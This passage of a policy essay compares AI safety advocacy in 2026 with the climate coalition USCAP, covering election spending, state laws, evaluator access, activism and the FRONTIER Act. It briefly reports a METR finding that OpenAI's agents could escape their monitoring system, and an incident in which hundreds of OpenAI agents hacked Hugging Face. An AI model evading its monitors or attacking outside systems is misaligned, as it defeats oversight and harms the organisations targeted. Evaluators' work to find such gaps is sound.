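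Leading the Future did no better in November. Its largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that most of the cryptocurrency and AI money in races it could have affected supported losing candidates. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money may still have made some legislators cautious, which election results cannot show.

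By then Brockman had reportedly decided not to give the rest of the $50 million. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits pressure from OpenAI's staff. Two months later Brockman and Altman published their proposal for limits. Brockman may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted voluntary limits and light regulation all along, since the two are compatible.

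Trade groups have opposed federal rules too. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that included measures against catastrophic risks. Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

### State laws in the place of EPA

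USCAP's companies wanted a federal law partly to avoid rules from the EPA and the states. Frontier developers now face transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says these laws and similar state bills are already influencing a possible federal law.

State AI laws threaten developers much less than EPA threatened utilities. Utilities could not know what equipment EPA would require or how much it would cost. Under the three AI laws, developers mostly have to publish safety plans and disclose how they handle severe risks. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes this as developers "grading their own homework." A company that already does this for California would save little if it no longer had to do it for Illinois. It has more reason to fear what states might pass next, such as a ban like the one New York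 dropped.

As in 2010, the government could also remove the threat of regulation and ask for nothing in return. The House's ten-year ban on state AI laws would have done so. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the administration, writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that some officials and their allies made the mistake of considering state transparency laws a bigger threat than the catastrophes those laws addressed.

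But the Senate's rules now favor supporters of regulation. Supporters of a carbon cap needed 60 votes to pass it, and companies that want Congress to override state AI laws usually need 60 too. When their allies tried to avoid that threshold by putting the ten-year ban in a reconciliation bill, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If talks on a federal law fail, the state laws stay in force, so safety groups can refuse an override unless they get strong federal rules in exchange. EDF's fallback was EPA, which was less secure because a president can appoint a new head of the agency but cannot repeal a California statute.

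The bills in Congress show both sides of this trade. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules. House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

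### Access for evaluators

EDF had trouble threatening to leave USCAP because it needed a law more than its partners did. Groups that test AI models depend even more directly on the companies that develop them, because they cannot examine a model if its developer withholds it.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* says that the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups can publish independently, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

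METR has already used access of this kind to criticize a developer. In a report that October, it described several ways OpenAI's AI agents could escape the system that monitored them. It also found that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models. OpenAI signed the November agreement with METR a few weeks after the report, so METR did not lose its access because of the criticism.

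This is the best recent evidence for engagement, because outsiders could not have found these gaps without the company's help. It does not show what would happen if a report threatened to delay an important product, and either company can still end its arrangement. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that developers can also "walk away at any time" from the voluntary tests run by a small federal office, and argues for mandatory reviews before release.

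Safety groups may soon depend on developers for money as well. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich AI company employees to donate to the handful of advocacy groups working in the field in Washington. He worries mainly that a few established groups will capture the money. Donors who still own shares would lose money under a law that held their companies back, though some may support it anyway.

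### Pressure from outside the talks

Many Americans are angry about AI, but safety groups have organized few of them. In November 2026 voters rejected data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sledge describes public outrage over these buildings and threats to jobs. Safety groups have held some protests, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes one outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. But *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* says that hardly any major safety organization has tried activism or coalition-building, and that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington. HCAN, by contrast, began building a national network of member groups in 2008, before Obama took office.

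The public's main worries also differ from those of the safety groups. *Notes* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of respondents were concerned about job losses, the most common answer, and 27 percent about AI that escapes human control, the least common. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that the climate movement stays united because its members agree on one goal, to slow and reverse warming. Screenwriters, neighbors of data centers and researchers worried about extinction share no such goal. She suggests that they meet regularly and look for one.

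In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht thinks a mass movement would be a mistake. He argues that people join movements to win specific demands, so a later change of goals can feel like betrayal and split the group. AI policy may need to change often as the technology does. 1Sky is a fair example of what he fears, since it opposed the last Senate climate bill over limits on the EPA that its members would not accept.

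Even a shocking event may achieve little unless somebody keeps up the pressure afterward. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Notes* compares the reaction to the aftermath of a hurricane, when people are alarmed for a while, others explain the danger away, and news coverage turns to other subjects. The comparison is slightly too pessimistic, because the White House accord came soon after. But the accord created no legal duties, and there were no organized voters to hold the companies that signed it to their commitments.

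### Whether to stay inside

People who favor working from within can point to results. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* reports that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met repeatedly with safety experts before he founded the UK's AI Security Institute and hosted the first international AI safety summit. Transformer also cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, parts of the European Union's AI Act, and the computing power that safety researchers have won for their work inside companies. But Trump canceled Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Leicht believes the time for relying on experts to persuade leaders is over, though he opposes a mass movement.

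Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, made the strongest public case for leaving. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), published on 8 October 2026, addressed researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He granted that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He argued that shareholders and competitors constrain even well-meaning executives, and he doubted that governments would regulate in time, "even while the companies ask for it."

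Bengio wants these researchers to join organizations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, so he is also recruiting. His advice works only if the departures slow the companies down, or if LawZero produces something the companies adopt. A researcher who leaves alone may be replaced by someone less careful.

Other critics worry that companies can use the safety research of those who stay to make continued racing look responsible, which Transformer calls "safetywashing." Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over the risk of human extinction, described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to do their own part of it safely.

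Events that autumn gave some support to each side. OpenAI's employees seem to have changed what their president did with his money, which former employees could hardly have done. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), some of Coxon's colleagues publicly endorsed his warning and kept their jobs. But his warning drew wide attention because he had quit. In BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), three former OpenAI researchers say they lost their jobs because they spoke up, which OpenAI denies.

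Bengio's appeal is also narrower than the question USCAP faced, since EDF's staff never worked for Duke Energy. Someone can leave a developer and still deal with it from outside. For example, Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every developer spend too little on safety, but he was moving to METR, which relies on developers for access.

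### Where the comparison breaks down

The first important difference is the number of companies. USCAP needed Congress because no agreement among its 26 companies could limit the nation's emissions. The FRONTIER Act would place its heaviest duties on roughly five developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

| Developer | How the bill defines it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports; report incidents |
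| Large | Also has $50 million in revenue and spends $1 billion on AI development over three years | Also publish a safety framework; register; have an audit every year |
| Very large | The same tests, at $5 billion and $10 billion | Also hire a licensed outside organization for continuous assessment |

A voluntary agreement among so few companies could achieve much more than one among utilities, but a single holdout could also undo more of it. The advantage may not last. *Notes* quotes researchers at GovAI, a policy institute, who warn that controlling development will become harder as more companies learn to build advanced models.

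Some developers also say that their own product could be catastrophic, which no utility said about coal power. Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council in autumn 2026. Bengio says their speeches were very similar to his own warning, but he does not think their companies act as though they believe it.

Frontier developers could believe that AI is dangerous and still race to build it. Suppose each of two developers values a joint slowdown at 3 points, a race at 2, racing while the other slows at 4, and slowing alone at 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would gain from a law that made them slow down together. A utility that joined USCAP only to get better terms would have preferred no law. A developer's support for binding limits can therefore be more believable than that utility's support for a cap, but its promise to slow down voluntarily is less believable.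 The best test of a developer's sincerity is whether it backs rules that a government can enforce against it.

Party lines are also less fixed on AI than they were on climate in 2009. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors include Obernolte, Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Both super PAC networks have an arm for each party. When Pew asked in 2025 about the growing use of AI in daily life, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited. In 2009 the parties were 40 points apart on whether the earth was warming. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, and people who share a concern may still disagree about legislation. Still, a bargain among insiders has a better chance under these conditions, as it did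 with acid rain in 1990.

That could change quickly. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won the South Carolina Senate race, called her Republican opponent "Data Center Darline." If more Democrats win by running against AI, Republicans may come to see regulating it as a Democratic cause.
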